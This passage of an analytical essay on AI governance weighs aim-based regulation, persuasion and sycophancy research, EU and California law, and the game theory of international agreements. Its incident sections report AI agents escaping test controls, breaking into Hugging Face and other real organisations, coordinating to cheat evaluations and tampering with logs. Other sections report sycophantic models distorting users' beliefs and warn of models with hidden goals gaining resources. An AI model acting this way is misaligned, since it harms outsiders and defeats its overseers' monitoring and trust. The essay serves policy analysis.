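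The assumption of 10% exposure has the least evidence behind it, and the result is proportional to that figure. It is also uncertain how far the effects cancel out. Rival campaigns with similar chatbots and budgets might cancel each other's efforts almost completely, as rival advertisers often do. But if most of the exposed voters use the same assistant and it leans one way, there may be little to offset its effect. Vargiu and Nai report that, across the countries and models tested, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Models can evidently differ in how well they work for different parties without being instructed to.

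Chatbots' effect on an actual election is much harder to study than their effect in a conversation. The experiments measured voting intentions in 2024 and 2025, with models older than many that voters could use in 2026. Measuring the effect on votes cast in 2026 would require comparing people who had discussed the election with a chatbot to similar people who had not. But people who choose to have these discussions may already differ in how undecided they are, and a comparison group becomes harder to find as more people use chatbots.

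### What people ask for in ordinary use

People often turn to ChatGPT for advice on their own initiative. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to United Nations University's summary of the June 2025 figures, 40% of messages asked ChatGPT to produce something and 49% asked for information or advice, or about 1.2 billion of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages.

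Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. The Fuqua School of Business's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* likewise describes most users as seeking guidance rather than having AI do their work. If this is right, influencing decisions is a large part of ChatGPT's purpose. The figures can't show how often people took the advice or whether it was better than what they would have relied on otherwise.

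Relying on an AI system for voting advice has political consequences. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) considers whether Google's Gemini could help people find the party closest to their own views. Learning about every party's policies takes a lot of time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so it is rational for most people to stay poorly informed. Some websites already try to help by using a questionnaire to match voters to parties. An assistant could do this more naturally, and more voters might then support parties they agree with. But people can inspect the method behind a questionnaire, whereas it is difficult or impossible to explain why a language model gave a particular answer. A voter who asks for a recommendation also has less reason to be suspicious than one arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

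### Flattery and the loss of judgement

The best evidence about harmful reliance comes from a study led by researchers at Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They usually couldn't observe what happened afterwards, so they mostly rated the potential for these effects.

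The severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The researchers found signs that a distorted belief had actually taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these two figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it so.

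The risk depended on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for these effects, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Some users let Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions about when to send them. A few who sent such messages later said things like "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude agreed with people who believed, because of technical glitches and coincidences, that the government or their family was persecuting them.

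Flattery was the most common way these conversations could distort beliefs, ahead of invented facts. In the persuasion experiments, an AI tried to change people's opinions, whereas a flattering assistant strengthens the opinions its user already holds. A test that looks only for changes of opinion would therefore not detect the problem.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to weaken their judgement. Developers have often trained models on such ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the more disempowering reply. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The quick correction is reassuring, but the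 episode also showed that one company could unintentionally change how an enormous number of people received advice, all at once.

These findings have limits. People can ask for help without losing their judgement. Sharma and colleagues point out that patients properly defer to doctors, and that someone who uses satellite navigation hasn't lost anything important by forgetting how to steer by the stars. The study covers one company's product, and the company used its own models to classify the data, though their ratings were within one level of severity of human ratings more than 95% of the time. The study also doesn't compare the product with other sources of advice, such as friends and horoscopes, which also lead people to send messages they regret, though nobody knows how often.

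Premise 3 seems true if it means that many people take deployed systems into account when making decisions. The evidence that these systems are already deciding elections is much weaker. According to the evidence on serious harm to individuals, the rate is very low but the number of people affected is large. How worrying that is depends on what those people would have done without the assistant.

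### What the law and the companies' own rules cover

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

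The shopping and health adviser that uses false claims to promote its sponsors would meet the first of these conditions. The harm would probably be too small if it sold someone an overpriced toaster, but the ban could well apply if it persuaded someone to replace a prescribed medicine with a sponsor's vitamins. The ban is less certain to cover Nadia's one-sided assistant, since a regulator would have to show that omitting the fees was deceptive and that the loss was significant. It is even less certain to cover an assistant that flatters users without being designed to. It is also unclear whether a changed vote is a significant harm to anyone, although a separate part of the Act classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk.

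Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The manipulation risk covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. But these duties apply only to models that pose "systemic risk", so they probably would not cover the companion app, whose model took only 10^24 operations to train.

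Companies have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the dangers it would measure before releasing a model. In April 2025 the company removed it from that list and left it to other policies, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a capability threshold to its framework for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

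The experiments give some support to each company's approach. A model's persuasiveness depends a good deal on its instructions, so a test of the model alone could miss what a campaign might do with it. This supports OpenAI's focus on use. But a ban on campaigning would not address a model that favours one side when ordinary users ask it for advice. Testing before release could find that bias. Neither approach would stop someone from downloading a small open-weight model and making it more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025.

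### Safeguards that fit the evidence

The most familiar safeguard is telling people that they are talking to an AI. People are entitled to know this, but it probably won't protect them much against persuasion. The voters in the *Nature* experiments knew and still shifted their views, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Nadia would learn more from a notice that the fund had paid for the recommendation. Vargiu and Nai suggest that developers should also have to disclose their goals in post-training, which would help outsiders find out whether a company had trained its model to win arguments or to keep people talking.

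Accuracy is also a matter for developers. If users can't tell which of a chatbot's claims are false, somebody else has to check them, including in conversations where the model has instructions to persuade, because that is when its accuracy fell. An evaluator could also ask the same questions on behalf of supporters of different parties and compare the answers. Evaluators would have to repeat these checks after each update, given how much two versions of GPT-4o differed. Judging from the debaters, limiting the length and speed of a chatbot's replies would also work, but it would make the assistant worse at explaining things.

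For harmful reliance, the evidence supports monitoring over a single test before release. Many of the worrying conversations grew worse over dozens of exchanges, which a short test would miss. Companies could report how often such conversations occur, using a method checked by outsiders, and regulators could ask whether a company was training its models on users' thumbs-up ratings, which people also give to flattery. States would find it easier to agree on these measures for medical or financial advice than for politics, because they disagree about what political speech is acceptable.

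### Whether the developer's aim makes a difference

None of these safeguards depends on whether a developer is trying to build AGI, just as in the case of Alder and Birch, the two companies with identical assistants. A defender of the aim-based argument might reply that developers pursuing AGI have a special motive to influence people. They need public support, money and permissive laws, and their assistants answer questions about AI policy every day. This is a good reason to test whether an assistant favours its maker's political interests, but companies that don't talk about AGI can have the same motive. Birch, which isn't trying to build AGI, would also gain if its assistant persuaded users to oppose a rule that cost the company money.

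## Whether rules on deployed systems reach the risks of building AGI

A rule against misleading answers would protect Alder's users and Birch's equally well, but it wouldn't necessarily make Alder's attempt to build AGI any safer. Defenders of the aim-based argument have to show that rules on products can do both.

Rules on deployed systems reach the risks of building AGI most easily when the product runs on the developer's most advanced model, because testing the product then also tests the AGI project. This is harder when the developer keeps its best models for its own use, and harder still when it sells nothing. Critics of premise 5 can therefore object that the most serious risks of an AGI attempt may arise during training, testing and internal deployment, before there is a deployed system for the rules to cover. Events in 2026 made this objection much stronger.

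### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, intending them to work without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around its controls, compromised part of its research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. The model behind most of this was for internal research, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. According to Greenblatt's summary of an outside investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, used an unauthorised message board. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test, but OpenAI found that their efforts did not improve their scores.

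Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. After repairs, the company restarted the tests. Hugging Face caught the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not say that its models were behind it until five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

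OpenAI surrounds ChatGPT with filters, monitoring and standing instructions, but it had not extended these to the tests, so its customers were better protected than Hugging Face. When it later ran its models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The incident is evidence that safeguards can work, but also that a rule covering only deployed systems can miss tests that need them.

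The account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July. That left out the May warnings and the week after 13 July, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI has little reason to invent its own failures, but it may not have found or disclosed them all.

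### Breaches that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, some as early as April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't detected anything.

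Anthropic regards these incidents mostly as operational failures, since the models generally mistook real systems for part of the exercise. That distinction is fair, but it matters less to the victims than to the engineers, and one model recognised that its target was real and carried on. Again, the safeguards on Anthropic's products would have blocked these actions, but the company switches them off for such tests to measure what the underlying model can do.

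One of the most common proposals for rules on release is to make developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they sell it, and both companies were running tests of that kind. A legal duty to test could therefore lead to more runs in which a powerful model works without its usual restraints. The rate was only one in 23,501 (six in 141,006), but developers run a great many tests. A government that requires the tests should also require developers to contain them, and that requirement would regulate development even if release triggered it.

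Neither incident came close to the catastrophes that Altman and Amodei described to the Security Council. The models were not AGI, the known damage was limited, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But the incidents show that a system with no outside users can still harm outsiders. Such incidents may be fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst.

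### Models that help to build their successors

A developer's models could also speed up its research until people can no longer check what the company is building. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is one level below full autonomy, which none of the measured work reached. The figure doesn't mean that Claude chose a quarter of Anthropic's research projects or replaced a quarter of its researchers.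 Anthropic produced the figure by using its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Fifty may be enough if the automated review is very good, but an outsider can't tell how good it is from these numbers alone.

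METR has since provided a more independent measurement. After spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, especially unreleased Anthropic models. Employees who used the most capable of these models said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is only their impression, and employees doing their own tasks faster doesn't make the whole company advance at the same rate.

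METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, and Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. CSET's report on a 2025 expert workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, notes that some observers expect automated research to make AI harder to understand and control, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. An acceleration of 1.9 times fits either view if it levels off, but the second view will be hard to maintain if the acceleration keeps compounding.

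Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it when progress is, or looks likely to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that, according to a document dated the day before, the company didn't think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

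Both answers can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's research. But a regulator with authority only over released models could have considered only the reassuring one. Meeting the threshold also doesn't prove that a catastrophe is near. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

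Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had warned about internal deployment a year earlier in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. It was concerned that a model with hidden goals could exploit its role in research to gain resources without the staff noticing. It also warned that, even if every model behaved perfectly, a company whose internal systems did the work of thousands of researchers could acquire enormous economic and political power out of public view. No test of a finished product would detect that power, because the product itself might be harmless. Among other remedies, Apollo recommended that companies set rules for who may use a system internally and for what, and share information about these systems with governments.

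### A developer with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, announced that its only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence. Sutskever said the company would do nothing else until it had built one. Investors nevertheless valued it at about $32 billion in 2025. Under the company's plan, a rule triggered by release would first apply when the superintelligence already existed.

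Sutskever has since become less committed to this plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw merit in staying out of commercial competition, but said the plan might change if superintelligence took a long time to build. He also thought it valuable for people to see powerful AI in use, and expected any release to be gradual. Another well-funded company could still adopt the original plan, and a rule that applied only on release would give it a small additional reason to do so.

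### Where the law draws the line

Many duties in the European Union's AI Act begin when a company "places on the market" a system or model, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, even for free. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, as well as models made solely for scientific research. Its preamble adds that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the code behind a commercial chatbot might well be essential in this sense, but the research model that OpenAI tested on breaking into software probably wasn't.

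However, the Act does cover development in part. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model passes the compute threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Once a model with systemic risk is on the market, its provider must assess risks from the model's development as well as its use.

California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. But the law also covers internal use. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model will circumvent their oversight, and must send the state quarterly summaries.

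SB 53's incident-reporting requirement may not cover intrusions like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in that intrusion. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI designed its test to provoke attacks on software, not on its own controls, and Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs. Both facts support treating the intrusion as reportable, but a company's lawyers could dispute every part of the definition.

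### Why release still matters

Rules on deployed systems still have some use, because a release is a public event with a date, and a regulator doesn't need an informer or an inspector to learn of it. Internal deployment has no such date, since an engineer might try out a model on Monday, share it with a colleague on Wednesday, and be running thousands of copies by the end of the month. According to NDTV, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders find it difficult to judge how quickly AI progress is accelerating because most of the research happens inside the companies.

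Releasing a model also gives it many more chances to do harm. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every million tasks. If its developer's staff give it 100,000 tasks a day, this happens once every ten days on average. If customers give it 200 million tasks a day, it happens 200 times a day. These numbers are invented, and they assume the rate stays the same, although a model inside the company may have weaker restraints and access to far more sensitive systems. With these numbers, the average internal failure would have to do 2,000 times as much damage as the average failure among customers for the totals to be equal. That is very unlikely for flattery or bad medical advice, but easier to imagine for a model that can alter its successor's training.

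Releasing a model also changes who uses it. A developer can vet its staff but not millions of customers, some of whom will try to use the model for fraud or cyberattacks. But a large and varied public also finds faults that no laboratory thought to look for, as happened with the overly flattering version of GPT-4o. If governments required companies to report such faults, developers and regulators could learn from them before models became more dangerous. This is one reason keeping every advanced model secret wouldn't obviously be safer. Sutskever had a similar second thought about his own plan.

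OpenAI could withdraw that version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded the parameters. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone with enough skill can train the safeguards out of the old one. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers acknowledge this risk while defending the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety. They also promise to be able to shut down models during training and internal use, but only models they control.

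A safeguard on an open-weight model itself can work reliably only until the model is published. OpenAI expects that open models will soon be about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. If it is right, a developer that discovers such an ability before publishing can keep the parameters private, but one that discovers it afterward can do little more than warn people. This is a strong argument for a rule tied to release.

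### Using market access to reach back into development

A rule that takes effect at release can still govern what happened earlier. For example, a company can't sell a drug until it has given regulators its trial results, and inspectors may visit the trial sites. A government could likewise bar a developer from selling a model without evidence that it had contained its tests, kept records of internal use and investigated serious incidents. A developer that expected to need this evidence would have a reason to start collecting it early.

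But in many countries a company needs a medicines regulator's permission before it first tests a drug on people, as well as before it sells the drug. Refusing to license the drug years later wouldn't help someone whom the trial had injured. Similarly, a ban on selling OpenAI's research model wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to sell it.

The condition would work better if it applied to the whole company. A government could let a developer sell AI products only if all of its models, including those it kept to itself, met certain standards. OpenAI earns a great deal from ChatGPT, so it would have a strong reason to protect outsiders from its research models too. The standards could include measures that companies have already chosen. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is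 false. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. A market condition could make both measures compulsory, so that companies couldn't quietly drop them later.

This seems to be the best answer to the objection that rules on products come too late, but it is only a partial one. Withdrawing a popular assistant would also punish the people who use it, so companies may doubt that a government would carry out the threat. The leverage also depends on how much a company needs the market. A government would have little leverage over a company that earned more by using its systems internally to trade shares or design medicines than it could by selling subscriptions, and none over a company that followed Safe Superintelligence's original plan.

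| Stage | Safeguards available | Risks they can catch | Risks they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice of large runs, protection of parameters, duty to pause | Theft, warning signs in early models | Abilities that appear only with new tools or uses |
| Testing | Containment, monitoring, outside review | Escapes from tests, dangerous abilities | Faults that the tests didn't look for, or that a model hides |
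| Internal deployment | Records of use, limits on permissions, incident reports | Sabotage, research that outruns oversight, hidden concentration of power | Effects on the general public |
| Release on the developer's computers | Filters, disclosure, monitoring, withdrawal | Misuse, manipulation, harmful reliance | Harm from models that the developer never releases |
| Open-weight release | Testing before publication, staged access | Abilities that are too dangerous to publish | Misuse of copies that people have already downloaded |

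Premise 5 of the aim-based argument therefore holds only for some of the risks. Rules on deployed systems deal best with misuse and harms to users, which can arise even when a developer has no interest in AGI. The rules would also have to cover the developer's conduct before release to help with the risks most closely connected with building AGI, such as a model that sabotages research or a company that can no longer follow what its own systems are doing.

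A company's stated aim of building AGI may be most useful to a regulator when the company has no product. Without customers, nobody outside the company will complain about faulty answers or notice changes in its models, so its announcement that it is building superintelligence may be the first sign that it needs watching. But a rule that covered only deployed systems would not give anyone the power to inspect the company's training runs or tests.

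## When safeguards need agreement between states

A single parliament could authorize inspectors to examine a company's training runs. California and the European Union have already passed laws covering part of what happens before release, without waiting for a treaty. Most of the other safeguards discussed so far could also be national laws. The argument for a global agreement therefore depends on premise 4, which claims that the risks cross borders and that no state or firm can contain them alone.

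### Why national rules might fall short

An AI system can harm a country that had no part in making it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives this as one reason global AI initiatives are becoming more common. The other is that development crosses borders. A company might write its software in California, train its model in Norway on chips made in Taiwan, and earn most of its money in India, and none of those governments would see the whole operation.

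Strict safeguards can also put a state's own companies at a competitive disadvantage. A company that spends three extra months on testing gives its foreign rivals three months to win its customers. Its government may hesitate to require the testing, because people abroad would share the benefit while its own industry bore the whole burden.

A company that dislikes a rule can move to a country without it. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* warns of a "regulatory race to the bottom", in which quick gains take priority over safety. Moving is hard because thousands of researchers would have to follow, but a company can keep its headquarters and rent computers abroad for one risky training run.

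Bengio and colleagues add that some governments lack the capacity to regulate AI, and that incompatible national standards can make safety measures less effective. They also list drawbacks of coordination, which limits sovereignty, can involve long negotiations, and leaves fewer countries trying different rules. The last drawback seems especially important for AI because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best. If every country adopts the same faulty test, no country's experience will show that another test is better.

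### Two states and one safeguard

Suppose two states each host an AI developer, and requiring safeguards costs a state $4 billion a year in inspectors' salaries and slower products. Omitting them costs each of the two states $3 billion a year in harm to its people. The table gives the total cost to one of the states, in billions of dollars a year.

| | The other state requires safeguards | The other state omits them |
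|---|---|---|
| This state requires safeguards | 4 | 7 |
| This state omits them | 3 | 6 |

A state that adopts safeguards alone bears 4 for them and 3 from the other state's developer, a total of 7, while the other state bears only 3. Each state therefore bears 1 less by omitting safeguards, whatever the other does. So both omit them and bear 6 each, although each would bear only 4 if both adopted them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement can solve it by making each state's safeguards depend on the other's.

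If the harm that a state does to itself by omitting safeguards rises from 3 to 5, national rules are enough. When the other state has safeguards, a state bears a total of 4 with its own safeguards and 5 without them. When the other state has none, the totals are 7 and 8. Each state therefore mandates safeguards for its own sake, whatever the other does. The harm to the other state is still 3, so a risk can cross borders without states needing an agreement about it.

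In general, let *c* be the cost of safeguards, *d* the domestic harm from omitting them, and *x* the harm to the other state. A state will act by itself if *c* is less than *d*. Both states gain from acting together if *c* is less than *d* + *x*. They need an agreement only in between, when

*d* < *c* < *d* + *x*.

The safeguards' cost of 4 lies between 3 and 6 in the first version of the example and is below 5 in the second. Safeguards that cost 9 wouldn't be worth having in either version. With more states the range widens, because each state is harmed by all the others. If ten states each did 3 units of harm at home and 3 to every other state, they would gain from joint safeguards that cost each of them up to 30.

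Competition for business can bring the dilemma back. Suppose the domestic harm is 5, but a state that acts alone also loses 2 units of business to the other. It then bears 9 and the other state bears 3. Each state is again better off without safeguards, whatever the other does. Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on whether firms move or lose customers to foreign rivals.

States may manage without a treaty if they face the same choice every year and each can see what the other has done. In the first version, a state that dropped its safeguards would save 1 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year in which the other retaliated. The threat of retaliation is a reason for restraint where harm builds up slowly, as it might with bad advice, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe that happens once.

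The developer's aim appears nowhere in the condition. It could matter only by changing someone's estimate of the harms.

### What happens in a race

In the two-state example, the problem is partly that each state ignores the harm it does to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which teams take too many risks even though a disaster would be as bad for them as for anyone else.

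In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with *e* = 1 considers it no better than a disaster.

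Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and one of them cuts its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, it adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

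or at complete safety if that fraction is above 1. The table works out the chance of disaster from the model's formulas for *μ* = 1, which means that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible lead in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | Chance of disaster if teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
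| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

These aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity between AI companies on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model suggests that, besides agreeing on safeguards, states could make a race safer by reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects. The two-state example leaves out this option.

The last column matters for anyone drafting an agreement, because governments that made developers reveal their progress, but did nothing else, could increase the danger. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy also makes trust harder to build. An agreement to be careful could hardly work without information about how careful each team is being, which is different from information about how far it has got.

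Developers' public statements may therefore do some harm in a race. When OpenAI gives a date for its automated researcher, rivals learn something about how far along it thinks it is. This would be a reason to worry about announcements of AGI, but supporters of the aim-based argument don't usually have it in mind, and it would apply equally to a leaked schedule.

The model leaves out people outside the race. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome. If several companies reach similar abilities within months of each other, as they often have, a company loses less by coming second and should be less tempted to skip precautions.

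### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

International law already has a rule for activities that are lawful in one country but dangerous to another. The International Law Commission (2001), a group of legal experts that drafts and codifies law for the United Nations, set it out in articles on hazardous activities. The state where the activity takes place must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. After pollution from the Swiss company Sandoz reached the Rhine in 1986, for instance, Switzerland accepted responsibility for not regulating its pharmaceutical industry well enough.

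Under the articles, risk includes both a small chance of disaster and a large chance of lesser but significant harm. Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government must act even if the company underestimated the risk or never noticed it. Governments must also keep looking for risky activities. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. A model that was harmless at release could likewise become dangerous when someone gives it new tools.

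Alder and Birch, the companies with identical assistants, are alike on this test too, because what each says it is building doesn't change the danger to people abroad. Developers' statements can still matter as evidence. After Altman and Amodei described the danger to the Security Council, the United States could hardly claim that no informed observer had noticed it, but that follows from their warning and not from their aim of building AGI.

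The duty is one of *due diligence*, which requires states to make a proper effort but not to guarantee success. McIntyre points out in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that it can be uncertain what conduct this requires. The International Court of Justice clarified this somewhat in its 2025 opinion on climate change. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the Court held that states must do more as the possible harm becomes more likely and more serious. A summary from the University of Auckland adds that the duty can cover activities that are insignificant individually but harmful together. If that reasoning extended to AI, a government could not excuse itself on the grounds that each of its developers added only a little to the risk.

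One obstacle to applying the Commission's articles to AI is their status. As of 2015, the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them. Pemmaraju (2023) writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly "took note" of them, which is less than adopting them. However, the general duty doesn't depend on the articles, since the Court had already recognised it for environmental harm in 1996.

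The other obstacle is that the articles cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit to exclude the effects of policies such as monetary policy. The articles might cover a model that escaped control and disabled a power station abroad. A model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen is a harder case, because a person's choice comes between the model and the disease. The articles would almost certainly not cover an assistant that misled foreign voters.

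Costa Rica holds that the duty also covers non-physical harm, including disinformation campaigns that harm individuals, but that is one government's position. Coco and Dias (2023) discuss due diligence in the use of AI in *'Handle with Care'*, published in a handbook on warfare.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They hold that this principle now applies well beyond the environment, and they combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which can require governments to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

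Extending the precautionary principle beyond the environment is the doubtful step. Druzin and colleagues support it with treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, but they also cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The principle is also hard to apply in practice. Slowing AI might delay medicines that would save many lives, so a government that took every uncertain danger seriously could find precautionary reasons both for and against slowing it.

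Even if the obligation exists, it falls first on the states where developers work. Those states could meet much of it by passing national laws and consulting their neighbours. The obligation gives the United States and China a reason to regulate, but it is weaker support for the claim that all states should adopt the same safeguards.

### People who had no say

The Commission's articles let a state that may suffer harm take part in managing the risk, but not veto the activity. This compromise is relevant to the remaining reason for international rules, which is that many people exposed to AI risks never agreed to bear them. If someone used an American model to start a pandemic, people in Lagos would be in danger, even though they can't vote in American elections.

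This complaint would still apply even if the United States chose the best possible safeguards for Americans. It is much stronger for some risks than for others. If a chatbot gave Nigerians bad advice, they could stop using it or their government could ban it, but neither could opt out of a pandemic or an AI that had escaped control.

It is reasonable to demand that states exposed to a serious risk have a say in what precautions others take, but not that every state consent. Some government would object to nearly any large project, and a veto would let it stop vaccine factories as well as AI. Governments also don't always represent their people.

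States given a part in negotiating safeguards may not use it to ask for more safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. Governments' first priority was building their own AI capacity, while most of the other groups put safety first. A government whose citizens have little access to AI may reasonably care more about gaining access than about restraining the technology. So the lack of consent is a good reason to open an agreement to every state, but it doesn't determine what the agreement should contain.

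### Which risks need a common rule

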